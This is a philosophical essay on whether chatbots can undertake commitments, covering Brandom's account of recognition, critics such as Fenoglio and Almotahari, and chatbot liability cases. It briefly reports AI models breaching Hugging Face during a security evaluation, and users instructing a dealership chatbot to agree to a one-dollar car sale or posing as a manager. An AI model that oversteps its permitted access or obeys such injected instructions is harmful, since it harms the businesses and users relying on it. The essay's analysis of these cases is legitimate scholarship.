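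It is less obvious why recognition should be transitive. Brandom begins with animals and their desires. Suppose a walker sees a monkey eat some red berries and stop, apparently satisfied. If she is now prepared to eat the berries when she gets hungry, she has treated the monkey as an authority on what is food, which Brandom calls *simple recognition*. It isn't transitive, because the monkey may not treat anyone else as an authority.

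She then meets a guide who has learned which monkeys are worth watching. If she accepts his judgement about that, she treats him as someone who can recognise others. Brandom calls this *robust recognition*, and he argues that it is transitive because accepting someone's authority over whom to recognise means recognising whomever they recognise. He says he leaves out some subtleties, presumably including the fact that people trust a doctor's choice of surgeon without trusting her choice of plumber. He does restrict the authority to a particular range of judgements, and to successful ones.

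Even so, the formal argument shows only that mutual recognition is enough for recognising oneself, provided that recognition is transitive, but Hegel's claim requires it to be necessary. The relation "is at least as tall as" is transitive and reflexive, yet between two people of different heights it runs only one way. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a master who recognises himself without recognising his servant.

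Brandom has another reason for thinking that self-consciousness depends on other people. The walker's own hunger makes her want to eat. She doesn't feel the monkey's hunger, so it can affect what she does only if she gives it some authority. Brandom concludes that creatures first learn to treat attitudes as having authority, rather than just as impulses, by attributing them to others. This is plausible as an account of how people come to understand themselves, but it shows at most that self-consciousness requires recognising others, not being recognised by them.

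The failure in the chatbot's case is easy to see if each arrow stands for "recognises":

- Two friends: Ann → Ben → Ann. The chain returns to its starting point, so each can recognise herself or himself.
- A user and a chatbot that recognises nobody: user → chatbot. The chain stops there.

The user loses nothing by this, because she has friends and colleagues who recognise her, but the chatbot has no other route to recognising itself. In a footnote, Brandom mentions his assumption that everyone recognises someone, which he thinks can go without saying. That is reasonable for a community of people, but critics deny that chatbots recognise anyone. If a chatbot recognised nobody and nobody recognised it, recognition could still be symmetric and transitive throughout the group without the chatbot recognising itself.

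Transitivity without symmetry has an odder result. People already ask chatbots which expert to believe, so some of them give a chatbot something close to robust recognition. Suppose a woman accepts a chatbot's judgement about whom to trust, and her brother accepts hers. He is then committed to accepting the chatbot's judgement too, even if he has never used one, and so is any other relative who accepts his sister's judgement. The brother can object that only successful judgements carry authority and that his sister is wrong about the chatbot. They would then have to argue about what the chatbot can do, and it wouldn't matter how many relatives had already accepted it.

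Another difficulty is that Brandom's story starts with hunger, which chatbots don't have. Since he thinks a computer could in principle take part in discursive practices, he must either treat desire as only one way to reach recognition or say what could replace it in a machine.

### Whether people do all the normative work

Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, denies that a language model recognises anyone. In *Asymmetric Communication*, written in July 2026, he describes conversation with a model as a new kind of language game in which people carry all the normative activity. He thinks it meets three conditions:

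1. Only the person receiving an output enforces standards of correctness, and those standards come from practices the model doesn't share.
2. Only people have commitments and are accountable. When someone acts on an output, the consequences fall on those who endorsed or deployed it.
3. An output has standing only if people take it up. If nobody reads it, it has none. If somebody reads and rejects it, it counts as a rejected move, but only because rejecting it is a way of keeping score.

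Fenoglio holds that a more capable model would meet these conditions just as fully, although its fluency would make them easier to forget. He therefore dislikes the word "hallucination" for a model's confident falsehoods. In his view, the model never undertook a commitment that it could fall short of.

Fenoglio says the same about more dramatic failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to do well in a security evaluation. He points out that people had chosen the objective, the permissions and the boundary the models crossed, and that human institutions answered for the breach.

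The breach is good evidence about who must deal with the consequences when a model goes wrong, but weaker evidence about who has commitments. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes, but the employees still made them. Löhr argues that responsibility for a chatbot's speech is best attributed to the chatbot, and would reject the second condition outright.

The third condition doesn't distinguish models from people. A note that falls behind a radiator has no effect on anyone's score, whether a model or a person wrote it. In Brandom's account of Hegel, a person's commitments, too, depend on other people attributing them to that person. So Fenoglio's case rests mainly on the first condition, that all the assessment happens on one side.

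But people and chatbots take turns at being the receiver. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her fill in an insurance claim for a stolen bicycle. She says she bought it in 2021, but later mentions riding it to work in 2019. The chatbot points out that the two statements can't both be true, asks which is right, and leaves the purchase date blank until she answers. It has tracked what she said, challenged her, and stopped taking her word on the matter, as the tourist did with the chatbot that contradicted itself about the museum.

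Some research suggests that models also respond to how people treat them. AlphaGalileo's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* reports a Lancaster University study in which Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper found that ChatGPT could answer impoliteness with impoliteness and eventually escalate. This is not strong evidence of scorekeeping, because someone who returns an insult may have no view about what the other person did wrong, and a program could return insults just by imitating quarrels in its training text.

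Other findings suggest that a model may easily be deterred from challenging what it is told. *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which language models that took on different professional roles showed authority bias and harmful compliance, much as people in hierarchies do. If the chatbot would have accepted both dates from someone it took to be a senior manager, it would have been behaving like the servant, who keeps his doubts to himself when the master speaks. That would make it a poor scorekeeper, but it wouldn't show that it keeps no score, since people also let their superiors' contradictions go unchallenged.

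Fenoglio would say that the chatbot's question about the bicycle is just another output and has no force until the user decides to take it seriously. She can ignore it, or start a new conversation in which she mentions only 2021. A chess player who disliked his club's verdict would have to find another club and persuade its members, but the user can often erase the score with a click.

How much this matters depends on how people use the system. If the insurer's own chatbot rejects the claim because the dates conflict, starting a new conversation may not help. Fenoglio could reply that the chatbot has only the authority the insurer lends it. But a human claims handler's authority also comes from the insurer, and nobody concludes from this that she isn't assessing anything.

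A different objection is that Fenoglio has made his view impossible to refute. He says his criterion is positional, not behavioural. To undertake a commitment, a speaker has to occupy a place in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge and sanction them, and where they bear the consequences of having their entitlements withdrawn. Fenoglio accepts that no behavioural evidence could show that a model meets this criterion, and says he designed it that way.

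A criterion like this can be falsifiable. Watching how a woman behaves won't show whether she is a Portuguese citizen, but an official can look it up. Similarly, applying Fenoglio's criterion would mean examining the practice as well as the model. People challenge chatbots, and they sometimes stop taking a chatbot's word, which is a sanction. It is harder to say whether the chatbot bears the consequences. An accountant whom people stop trusting loses her clients and her reputation, whereas it is a chatbot's developer who loses money when people stop trusting the chatbot. However, if giving up one commitment for another is enough to have something at stake, as Brandom suggests, a chatbot that drops its preferred recommendation because it conflicts with an earlier claim has at least done the right sort of thing.

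These are facts about a practice, and people can investigate them. Some of them concern behaviour, since assessment is *mutual* only if both sides assess. So Fenoglio can't easily maintain both that commitment depends on taking part in mutual assessment and that nothing a model does is relevant to whether it takes part. If he discounts whatever the model does because the model has no place in the practice, and says it has no place because it doesn't assess anyone, his argument is circular in the same way as Sambrotta's.

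He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system the position it lacks. So he is mainly claiming that a model can't acquire commitments on its own by becoming more capable. Brandom would agree, since a brilliant chess player who had never met anyone would have no standing in any club.

In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti uses Habermas's theory of communication to reach a conclusion close to Fenoglio's, but his reason depends on what chatbots can do. He argues that they aren't proper communicative agents because they adapt to what users type instead of reflecting on norms and changing course accordingly. This makes his argument more open to counterevidence than Fenoglio's. If a chatbot kept objecting to a user's unfair plan after she made clear that she wanted praise, it would not be adapting to her wishes. Monti could still ask whether its developer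 had simply trained it to object.

### Respect that goes unreturned

*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) argues that people who recognise chatbots offend against their own dignity if the chatbots can't recognise them in return. The argument concerns second-personal respect, an idea associated with the philosopher Stephen Darwall. We show this respect when we treat another person as having the authority to make demands of us. If a stranger on a bus says "Get off my foot!", we move because he is entitled to insist on it, and not only because we are hurting him.

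This respect requires each party to accept the other's authority. Van der Rijt and colleagues hold that chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities to do this, so it misfires when people show it to them. Acknowledging an authority that never acknowledges you is a form of submission. They compare chatbots to the horse that the Roman emperor Caligula is said to have planned to make a consul. The horse would have gained nothing from the office, but deferring to it would have humiliated the senators.

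In Hegel's terms, the user has taken the servant's role and given the master's to something that can't fill it. That seems a fair description of someone who apologises to a chatbot for wasting its time or asks its permission to change the subject. It fits less clearly with someone who demands to know why the chatbot contradicted itself. Any demand treats its target as able to answer, so she gives the chatbot some standing, but she is exercising authority over it rather than submitting to it. The argument also assumes that chatbots lack the relevant capacities, and though it gives people a reason to care whether they do, it provides no evidence for that assumption.

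In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) reasons in the opposite direction, from what people owe chatbots to what chatbots can do. Almotahari starts from the British philosopher Paul Grice's view that conversation is normally cooperative, with each speaker trying to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Almotahari thinks this requires *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to what one's partner wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Someone shows no discursive respect if they ask a lost-looking stranger at a railway station whether he needs help finding something, then say "I was just curious" and walk off.

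Almotahari argues that anyone who receives discursive respect in a joint project that depends on cooperation ought to return it, because accepting it without returning it is mooching. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them the same, but they don't seem to. Someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering doesn't owe it the explanation or apology they would owe a friend for walking away while the friend was talking. Almotahari concludes that current models have no discursive respect and can't speak cooperatively. Since people normally pass on knowledge by giving their word to a partner in a cooperative exchange, the models can't make assertions either.

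Some people feel they ought to be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to video-game players who dislike hurting a virtual dog even though they know it isn't real.

It is hard to dispute that users owe a chatbot no apology for closing the tab, but this doesn't prove that the chatbot gives their goals no weight, because there are other possible explanations. People can release each other from the duty to return a courtesy. If a friend explaining something at a party says, "Wander off whenever you like," her listener can leave mid-sentence without wronging her, even though she has been thinking about what he wanted to know. A company that sells a chatbot for people to use and leave at any time has created a similar arrangement.

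Almotahari also allows an exception for very young children and pets. An adult can show a small child discursive respect without being owed any in return, because the adult is more capable and acts as a caretaker. A chatbot that explains a tax form to a confused user may be the more capable party. If the exception covers the chatbot, the user would owe it no discursive respect even if it did have such respect for the user. The closed tab would then not be evidence of whether it does.

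Almotahari's account of the exception suggests a reason not to extend it to chatbots. Exchanges with small children don't count as full Gricean conversations because nobody expects a small child's words to carry the usual implications beyond their literal meaning. People do expect this of chatbots. A user who asks whether a restaurant's food is good and is told "The view is lovely" will infer that it isn't. This creates a different problem, because if such implications are a sign of cooperation, conversations with chatbots show that sign. Almotahari could say that the user supplies the cooperation and only imagines that the chatbot does too, but the closed tab alone doesn't establish that.

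Almotahari suggests that we can owe discursive respect only to something that can suffer a particular kind of harm, such as being made to feel small. A model that could suffer this harm might qualify. This view is easier to test than Fenoglio's, at least in principle, but it ties cooperation to feeling, and Brandom doesn't think understanding requires feeling.

Even if Almotahari is right about cooperation, it doesn't follow that chatbots have no commitments. A swindler who sells a forged painting as genuine doesn't care what his customer wants to know, but he has still committed himself to its being genuine, and she can hold him to that in court. Almotahari would point out that the swindler could have cooperated, whereas a chatbot cannot. But the customer has to prove what the swindler told her, not that he was capable of cooperating.

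### Second-class members

In the 2018 interview, Brandom told Frápolli and Wischin that computers are "already second-class members of our discursive community", as opposed to "full-fledged members". He was comparing two things that computers might achieve. One was to join in practices that people already have, using words that people have made meaningful. The other was for a group of computers to give their own messages meaning. He expected the first to be much easier because people already treat computers as reporters.

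Brandom didn't say exactly what second-class membership involves. If it only means that people use a machine's readings, a smoke alarm is a member too. In a stronger sense, a second-class member would be like a foreign resident who pays taxes and can be sued but can't vote. People could hold a chatbot to its claims and make it withdraw them, but its own objections would count only if a person decided to take them up.

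The distinction between simple and robust recognition gives a more exact answer. On this reading, people recognise a second-class member as an authority on certain things, such as tomorrow's weather or the meaning of a word, and a full member as an authority on whom else to recognise. Computers in 2018 mostly had the first kind of standing. Chatbots now often have some of the second, as when a user asks one which of two historians is more trustworthy, or a teacher lets one mark essays. But a student who disputes the mark will usually appeal to the teacher, whose judgement overrides the chatbot's.

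This reading fits uneasily with Brandom's account of Hegel, on which the content of a commitment comes from a negotiation where the speaker and those who hold her to her word each have some authority. Suppose a chatbot recommends a waterproof watch, and the user complains that it stopped working when she went diving. The chatbot replies that it had meant waterproof in the rain. If the user considers this excuse on its merits, perhaps pointing out that she had mentioned diving, she gives the chatbot some say in what it was committed to. If she refuses to consider any excuse, she alone decides what it was committed to. On Brandom's view, that isn't enough to give the commitment a definite content, because whatever seems right to her will be right.

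The servant was a second-class member too. The master took his word that the horses were ready, and punished him if they weren't, but would never have let him demand a reason, though he was capable of demanding one. So a speaker's low standing may reflect what it can do or only what others allow it to do, and people have often had less standing than they deserved. Low standing deprives a smoke alarm of nothing, because it has no objections to make. A chatbot that asks its user to explain two conflicting dates at least appears to have one. The user has the power to ignore the question, but ignoring it doesn't show that it needed no answer.

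## The child and the ignored manager

Parents talk to toddlers as though toddlers could make promises, and most toddlers grow into people who can. In *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (2014), the philosopher Quill Kukla describes a factory manager whose workers hear her orders as requests, and she can't get them to do what she says. If attitudes can help give one speaker an ability and deprive another of her authority, users' attitudes might do a great deal to make a chatbot capable of commitment.

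### A promise to stay in bed

A father asks his two-year-old to promise that she will stay in bed. "Promise," she says, and four minutes later she is on the stairs. "You promised!" he says, and carries her back up.

Brandom (2018) describes making a claim as using one's authority to make oneself responsible, and a promise presumably requires at least as much. By that standard the girl hadn't promised anything, because, like the parrot, she didn't yet understand what her words ruled out, such as sitting on the stairs. She had learned that when she said "promise", her father kissed her and turned off the light. At six, she may argue that she only promised to stay in bed until she got thirsty. By then she can certainly make promises, since she is looking for a way out of one. Her father helped bring this about by treating her as though she already could.

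A coach can make someone a swimmer by *causing* her to be able to swim. Good lessons can fail, the pupil might have learned without them, and she will still be able to swim when the coach retires. Voters can make someone a mayor because their votes *constitute* the candidate's victory. Under the town's rules, winning consists in getting the most votes, so a candidate who gets the most votes cannot fail to win.

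The father is much more like the coach. His efforts take years and may fail, and a grandmother could have done the same job. If being committed were just a matter of being treated as committed, the girl would have broken a promise on the first night, and his later teaching would have improved her conduct without giving her a new status. Few parents believe this. The father says "You promised!", but he doesn't conclude that his daughter is untrustworthy, as he might if a lodger broke a promise within four minutes.

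The child's case supports the causal claim that treating someone as a speaker can help turn her into one. It is also some evidence against the strongest constitutive claim, that this treatment is enough to make her committed. A weaker constitutive claim could still be true. Once she understands promises, being bound by one may consist partly in other people being right to hold her to it. Her upbringing would then explain how she became able to promise, but not what her promises consist in.

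The pragmatist faces a further difficulty. Saying "You promised!" to the child on the first night made sense, even though it wasn't true, because it helped her learn. So having good reason to treat someone as committed isn't enough to make them committed. The reason has to lie in what that person has said and can understand. Similarly, if a chatbot gives better answers when a user sternly reminds it of what it said earlier, the user has a reason to be stern with it, but this doesn't show that the chatbot has committed itself to anything.

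### What a user can teach a chatbot

Suppose a man is practising Spanish with a chatbot and asks it to correct every mistake. It agrees, then leaves three uncorrected. "You said you'd correct everything," he complains, and for the rest of the evening it does. His complaint has an effect because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, which now includes the complaint.

But the complaint doesn't ordinarily change the trained network. If the man starts a new conversation the next day, and the product has no memory of the old one, the chatbot will have learned nothing from it. The girl on the stairs may also have forgotten the details by morning, but her father's reaction can still have changed her slightly. A company may later train another model on conversations like this one, so the complaint could have a lasting effect, but only as one of a very large number of influences on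 a system the man may never use.

A chatbot's closest equivalent to an upbringing is the training its developer gives it before release. A father who teaches his daughter to promise also holds her to her promises. This training separates those two jobs, because the people who rank a chatbot's answers may never use the finished product, and its users arrive when most of the teaching is over.

This difference matters less than it might seem. A woman's promise to her employer binds her even though her employer had no part in teaching her to promise. If training has already given the chatbot the abilities that commitment requires, its users don't need to supply them, and if it hasn't, one evening of complaints is unlikely to. The man did something closer to reminding an absent-minded colleague of what she agreed to do. She may do it only because he reminded her, but she had already agreed to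 it.

### Whether a speaker has to mind being corrected

Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, gives accountability a much larger role. He claims that people can train models as language users only so far as they hold them accountable. He starts from a dispute about authorship. The journal *Nature* and two associations of editors had called for a ban on listing ChatGPT as an author of scientific papers. They allowed that it might contribute to science but said it couldn't take responsibility for its output. Sambrotta thinks this position credits ChatGPT with too much, because anything that can't take responsibility for what it produces isn't a competent user of language.

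Sambrotta reaches this conclusion by distinguishing, as he does in his 2026 commentary, between following the rules of inference and merely behaving in a way that fits them. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he argues that finding a representation of the rule inside a machine would not settle which of these it does, because a machine that had to consult a rule to act correctly would need another rule for consulting the first one correctly, and so on without end. The same goes for people. His title adapts Wittgenstein's remark that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of.

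Sambrotta thinks we should ask instead whether other people can assess the machine's attempts as right or wrong, and whether it can learn from its mistakes when they reward or punish it. He thinks today's systems fail this test because they can't suffer or enjoy anything, and so can't appreciate a punishment as a punishment. He allows that highly interactive systems might one day be agents with rights and responsibilities.

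The end of this argument doesn't fit well with its beginning. Sambrotta first says we can't find out whether a machine follows rules by looking for something inside it, and then makes the answer depend on whether it can suffer, which sounds like something inside it. If he says that appreciating a punishment is a matter of how one responds to it, then it is relevant that a chatbot told of a mistake will often correct it and check the rest of its work for similar ones.

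People probably don't learn language mainly by suffering for their errors, either. When a child says "I goed to the park", her mother says "You went to the park, did you?" and the child eventually says "went" without having been punished. Promising may be different, because a child who didn't mind losing her father's trust might never see the point of keeping her word. That would be a good reason to think a chatbot can't learn to promise as children do, but not to think it can't learn at all.

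Sambrotta's argument also conflates two claims that the child's case helps to separate. The causal claim is that accountability is needed to *train* a language user. The constitutive claim is that exercising authority and taking responsibility are part of *being* one. The child's case gives some support to the causal claim, but it shows only that holding her accountable is one way of teaching her. It can't establish the constitutive claim, because her father held her accountable for years before she could take responsibility for a promise.

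### Orders that become requests

Kukla's manager, Celia, has every ability the toddler lacks. As Townsend recounts the example in *Discursive Injustice and the Speech of Indigenous Communities*, Celia runs a factory floor, and her job both allows and requires her to give orders to a mostly male workforce. She words them as any other manager would, but the men usually don't comply, and they call her ungrateful and worse.

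Celia's workers treat her orders as requests. They refuse without explaining themselves, and on the rare occasions when they do what she says, they are annoyed that she isn't grateful. An order from someone with the authority to give it creates an obligation, so a worker who disobeys owes an excuse, and one who obeys can't expect thanks. Someone who receives a request is free to refuse, and should be thanked if he agrees. Kukla concludes that the workers' response, which philosophers of language call *uptake*, turns Celia's orders into requests.

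Earlier work on silencing described a different failure, in which a woman says "No" to a man's sexual advances but fails to perform the act of refusing because he doesn't recognise that she means to refuse. Celia does perform an act, but a weaker one than she intended and was entitled to perform. Kukla points out that nobody fully controls what their words count as, and calls the distortion *discursive injustice* when it systematically affects members of a disadvantaged group and makes their position worse.

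This rests on a view about normative statuses in general. Kukla writes that they "cannot exist unless they have practical social cash value," and that they depend on how people are disposed to act. Townsend illustrates the idea with a pot plant. If he announces that its name is now Greg and everybody goes on calling it Jermaine, he hasn't renamed it.

That seems right about the plant, but it would let the workers' prejudice excuse them for ignoring Celia. If their uptake made her order a request, they never disobeyed an order, and at a disciplinary hearing they could truthfully say that she had only asked.

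Kukla can answer that Celia is still entitled to give orders even when she fails to give one. Similarly, if corrupt officials throw away a citizen's ballot, she may not have cast a vote that counts, but they have wronged her because she had the right to cast one. On this account, prejudice can make a speaker's act fail without removing her entitlement to perform it.

But Celia's entitlement is a normative status too. If such statuses depend on how people are disposed to act, somebody must be disposed to respect hers. Perhaps the directors would back her if she complained. If neither they nor a court would, however, her entitlement would seem to disappear, and with it the reason for calling her treatment unjust. People could then wrong Celia only as long as the prejudice against her stayed fairly mild, which would be a strange result.

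Townsend's main example raises the same problem outside the factory. The Anangu, an Aboriginal community in central Australia, have been the recognised owners of Uluru since 1985. Their law forbids visitors to climb the rock, and a 2004 visitors' guide quotes an elder who says, "You shouldn't climb it!" But the government agency that ran the park with them maintained a handrail up the rock and, in good weather, put up a sign saying the climb was open. Tour companies told their customers to make up their own minds. Townsend argues that this turned an order into a gentle request to respect the local culture. The climb closed in 2019.

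It seems more accurate to say that a tourist who climbed Uluru in 2004 did what the owners had forbidden than that he declined the elder's request, perhaps discourteously. Kukla's approach explains very well why the prohibition had so little effect, since visitors could infer from everything there, from the handrail to the sign, that they could ignore it. But the fact that people ignore a prohibition doesn't mean that nobody issued it.

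### The reply from proper attitudes

Brandom can say this more easily than Kukla, because for him a status depends on how it would be proper to treat someone, not just on how people do treat her. Celia's workers ought to have treated her words as an order, so they were obliged to comply and didn't. They undertook to follow their manager's orders when they took the job, whether or not they acknowledge this when the manager is a woman.

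At the factory, the proper response to Celia's orders is clearly to obey them, because the company's rules give her authority. The workers presumably obeyed when a man in the same post used the same words. To justify treating Celia differently, they would need a reason why a woman's orders don't count, and their contract contains none.

The reply is much less secure when the rules themselves exclude someone. *On the Genealogy of Norms*, an Oxford thesis that discusses Brandom at length, gives the example of a woman on a company's board. In one version, the company's articles give every member an equal say, but the men dismiss whatever she contributes. In another, the articles bar women from the board. The thesis argues that Brandom's account of recognition helps explain what is wrong in the first version, where the men break the rules, but not in the second, where they follow them. Casuso,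 in *Countering the Pathologies of Recognition*, adds a third possibility. A scholar who puts most of her effort into teaching may complain that a committee applied its standards wrongly, that the standards undervalue teaching, or that nobody will let people like her help decide what the standards should be.

Dieleman (2025), in *Norms and novelty in the space of reasons*, raises this point against Brandom's whole system. Brandom uses "we" for creatures who give and ask for reasons, but for much of history men excluded women from the practices that were supposed to display this ability. Dieleman contends that Brandom's theory can't help us understand that exclusion, or explain how women gained access to the space of reasons or might gain it now. The problem may be that if belonging to the practice depends on recognition by those who already belong, then women whom no member recognised were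 outside it. They couldn't demand to be let in, because a demand is a move that only participants can make.

A defender of Brandom should deny that the women were ever wholly outside the practice of giving reasons. A nineteenth-century husband who thought his wife unfit to vote might ask her to explain the household accounts, believe her about the children's health and complain when she contradicted herself. He treated her every day as someone who gives reasons, and so had a commitment that conflicted with his opinion about voting, which she could point out. On this view, women could use the standing that men already gave them in some matters to claim it in others, and men's failure to recognise that claim didn't invalidate it.

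This reasonably answers part of Dieleman's criticism. It explains how women could have been entitled to more than men granted them, and how they could argue for it from within the practice. It doesn't explain why men refused to listen for so long, or why some eventually listened. Explaining that probably requires a history of property, schooling and political organisation, which a theory of commitment doesn't contain.

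It also helps least where people are most completely excluded. The thesis objects that Hegel's master hears the servant's words as words before denying them authority, while some speakers' words aren't heard as words at all. Huetter-Almerigi (2025), in *Who or What Governs the “Game of Giving and Asking for Reasons”?*, traces the problem to Brandom's order of explanation. Brandom first asks whether someone is rational, and then whether she is a person. The American philosopher Richard Rorty starts by presuming that she is a person and then tries to interpret what she says as reasonable. Huetter-Almerigi prefers Rorty's order because Brandom's makes it very hard to recognise a voice that doesn't already sound like reasoning to those in charge.

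Extending Rorty's presumption to every human being is good policy, but it would be less helpful for finding out about chatbots, because it assumes most of what people want to know. The people who excluded women made the mistake of ignoring abilities that women displayed every day. Someone who doubts a chatbot's standing isn't repeating that mistake if they have examined what it can do and honestly report that it falls short, although someone who refuses to look might be.

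### Too little credit and too much

Prejudiced listeners give a speaker too little credit, but listeners can also give her too much. Suppose Celia tells the workers that she will ask the directors about a Christmas bonus, and they all believe she has promised them one. If uptake settled what she had done, she would now owe them the money. She doesn't, because "I'll ask" isn't a promise to pay, however many people hear it as one. Their mistake doesn't bind her, just as their contempt doesn't cancel her orders, because in both cases they didn't take her words as it was proper to take them.

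A pragmatist who uses this reply to protect Celia must also accept that users, whether generous or hostile, cannot create or remove a chatbot's commitments by misjudging what it said or can do. It would be unfair to keep the protection but drop the limit on generous users by holding that attitudes can add to a person's standing but never reduce it. That rule might be attractive for something like honorary citizenship, which nobody minds receiving. But commitments are burdens, as the bonus shows, and letting an audience impose them at will would be as unfair to the speaker as letting it ignore her.

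Actual attitudes still have some effect. *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (Langton, 2015) discusses how words can create a new obligation, as when one person makes a promise or a master gives a slave an order. When the master gives an order, what counts as permissible changes to fit what he says, which philosophers call *accommodation*. This can produce a bad norm as easily as a good one. Accommodation also happens in more innocent settings. After a road accident, a passer-by with no official position may start directing traffic. Once the drivers go along with it, he has something like the authority to tell the next one to wait.

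The drivers give him that authority, and he would lose it if they stopped co-operating. But they can give it to him only because he can do the job. He watches the oncoming lane and can tell an impatient driver why she has to wait. If they had stopped for a scarecrow whose arm moved in the wind, they would have made a mistake, and the scarecrow would not have gained any authority however long they waited.

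Users' attitudes can't settle whether a chatbot is more like the passer-by or the scarecrow. Suppose two people use the same Spanish tutor, and it tells each of them that it will correct every mistake. One takes this as a promise and the other as an empty pleasantry. If uptake were decisive, the tutor would have committed itself to the first user but not the second, although it said the same thing and could do the same things in both conversations. If only proper attitudes count, at least one of them is wrong about the tutor. To defend her view, the first user would need evidence beyond her own belief, for instance that the tutor connects what it said with the next mistake it sees, and that it accepts her complaint when she catches it missing one.

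## The airline chatbot and the question of who is committed

Courts have begun to hear from people who lost money because they relied on what a chatbot told them. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims in British Columbia, held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline charged less to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The phrase "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline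 ruled out such requests once the trip was over.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, a few days later, a ticket back for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the lower fare on 17 November and in February, after many emails, sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. But the employee also pointed out that the answer had linked to the correct page. The airline offered a $200 coupon but no refund.

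Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and described it as "a remarkable submission." The words "separate legal entity" are his, though people often attribute them to the airline. Taken at face value, the airline's argument would also have freed it from liability for what its human staff told customers.

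Rivers replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. The airline hadn't explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A scorekeeper would say that the airline had made two incompatible claims and couldn't withdraw one in favor of the other after the customer had acted.

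Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and didn't treat the chatbot's answer as a promise it had to keep. Negligent misrepresentation requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly said something untrue or misleading, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The damages were much the same as if the airline had been made to keep a promise, because Rivers measured the loss against the bereavement fare, which an employee had put at about $380 each way. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

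The prices and taxes he listed give damages of $670.88, but he made two mistakes in adding them up. The airline owed the lower sum because a tribunal with the authority to order payment had ordered it, even though the order didn't make the addition correct.

The case went partly as a pragmatist would expect. Because Moffatt reasonably acted on the chatbot's answer, Air Canada came to owe money that nobody had meant to promise. But Moffatt had held the airline responsible all along, not the chatbot. There is no sign that Moffatt went back to the chatbot and asked it to stand by its answer. The screenshot was evidence of what Air Canada had said. Since neither Moffatt nor the tribunal tried to hold the chatbot to anything, the case can't show whether they would have succeeded.

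### A Chevrolet for a dollar

Two months before that ruling, Chris Bakke tried a chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, he instructed it "to agree with anything the customer says" and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then offered a dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted in the words he had given it. Futurism reported that the offer wasn't binding and that Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, shut it down on the dealer's site. Nobody seems to have asked a court to enforce the sale.

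Contract law gives little support to the argument that the sale bound no one because the chatbot didn't mean what it said. Hoffman, writing about how American courts decide whether people have made a contract, quotes *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a well-known judgment on which the parties' "mental assent" isn't required. Zehmer had agreed, in a note on the back of a restaurant bill, to sell his farm, and later said he had been joking. The buyer had good reason to think he was serious, so the court made him sell.

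The problem with Bakke's bargain lay with Bakke, the buyer. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) quotes the definition of an offer in the Restatement, a standard summary of American contract law. An offer must justify the other person in understanding that his agreement will conclude the deal. Bakke had no such justification, because he had dictated the offer himself. A human trainee who repeated the line on a customer's orders wouldn't have bound the dealership to that customer either, so the result doesn't depend on the speaker being a machine.

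A less absurd bargain shows how much depends on who is relying on the chatbot's words. According to The Decoder, another user, Colin Fraser, pretended to be a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what to offer. He got it to cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and add a luxury weekend at a resort. A stranger shown the same offer might reasonably have believed the price, though not the weekend, but Fraser couldn't because he knew the offer came from his own instructions.

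In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted general rules for such cases in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties agree otherwise, what an automated system does counts as the act of the person who uses it for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an act that they knew, or should have known, this person could not reasonably have expected. Bakke plainly fails that test, while Moffatt would probably pass it because there is nothing odd about a 90-day limit on refunds.

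The two cases count against the view that people's actual attitudes are enough to create a commitment. Bakke would not have gotten a Tahoe however long he treated the dealer as bound. Moffatt succeeded because it was reasonable to take the chatbot's answer as the airline's word, and Rivers explained why.

### Whose statement is it?

In May 2026, two German courts examined more closely whether what a company's AI system says is the company's own statement. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued Aesthetify, which is run by two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic surgery, the chatbot on the company's website said yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training. The company hadn't claimed anywhere else on its site that they had, and it maintained that the developer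 had trained the chatbot only on the company's own accurate texts.

The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided on its answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm accepted that nobody had decided on these particular answers, but replied that the company had decided to use the chatbot and could control it. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers, partly with a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The judges called the chatbot a technical means of communicating with customers, not a third party. They left open whether a company is also liable for a falsehood that a user provokes with a loaded question, as Bakke did.

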